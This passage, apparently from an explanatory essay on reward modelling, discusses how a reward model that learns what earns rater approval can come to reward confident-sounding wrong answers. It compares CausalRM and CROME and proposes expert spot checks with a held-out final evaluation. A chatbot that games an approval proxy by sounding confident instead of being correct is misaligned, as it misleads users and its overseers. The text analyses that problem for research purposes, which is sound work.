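Even a reward model that has learned exactly what causes approval may reward the wrong thing. Suppose a confident tone adds 1 point to a rater's approval, and a correct answer adds 3 points if the rater can check it and 0 otherwise. Editing only the tone would change the rater's choices, and this might hold for every group of raters. Tone would then pass every test of invariance, because it is a cause of approval. But when raters can't check the answer, the reward model would give a confident wrong answer 1 point and a hesitant correct one 0.

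The mistake here is choosing approval as the goal. The relationship between tone and approval is stable, but developers want correct answers, and approval is only a proxy for them. With better data on approval, developers would estimate the wrong relationship more precisely.

CausalRM and CROME handle this differently. CausalRM defines its causal part by how well it predicts people's choices, so a perfect version would still include tone in this example. CROME could exclude tone if Gemini left it off the list of attributes, even though raters respond to it. That might bring the reward closer to the goal, but it relies on Gemini to identify what makes a good answer. Approval data can't show which causes of approval should count, so someone has to decide.

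Developers can measure the goal directly in some subjects. The maths and factual questions above have known answers, which allowed Yang and colleagues to find real gains and Lamparth and colleagues to find real damage. Miller and colleagues' definition of improvement then applies to the chatbot as it does to students, because it compares the goal before and after training, regardless of how the score changed.

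For questions without an answer key, developers could give experts enough time and access to sources to check a random sample of the trained chatbot's answers. The sample has to come from the trained chatbot because its answers may have flaws that were rare in the earlier data. The experts' verdicts are also a proxy, but a more trustworthy one as long as training does not reward the chatbot for favorable verdicts. If developers keep retraining until the experts are satisfied, they are selecting for the experts' approval too, so they should reserve some experts and questions for a final check.
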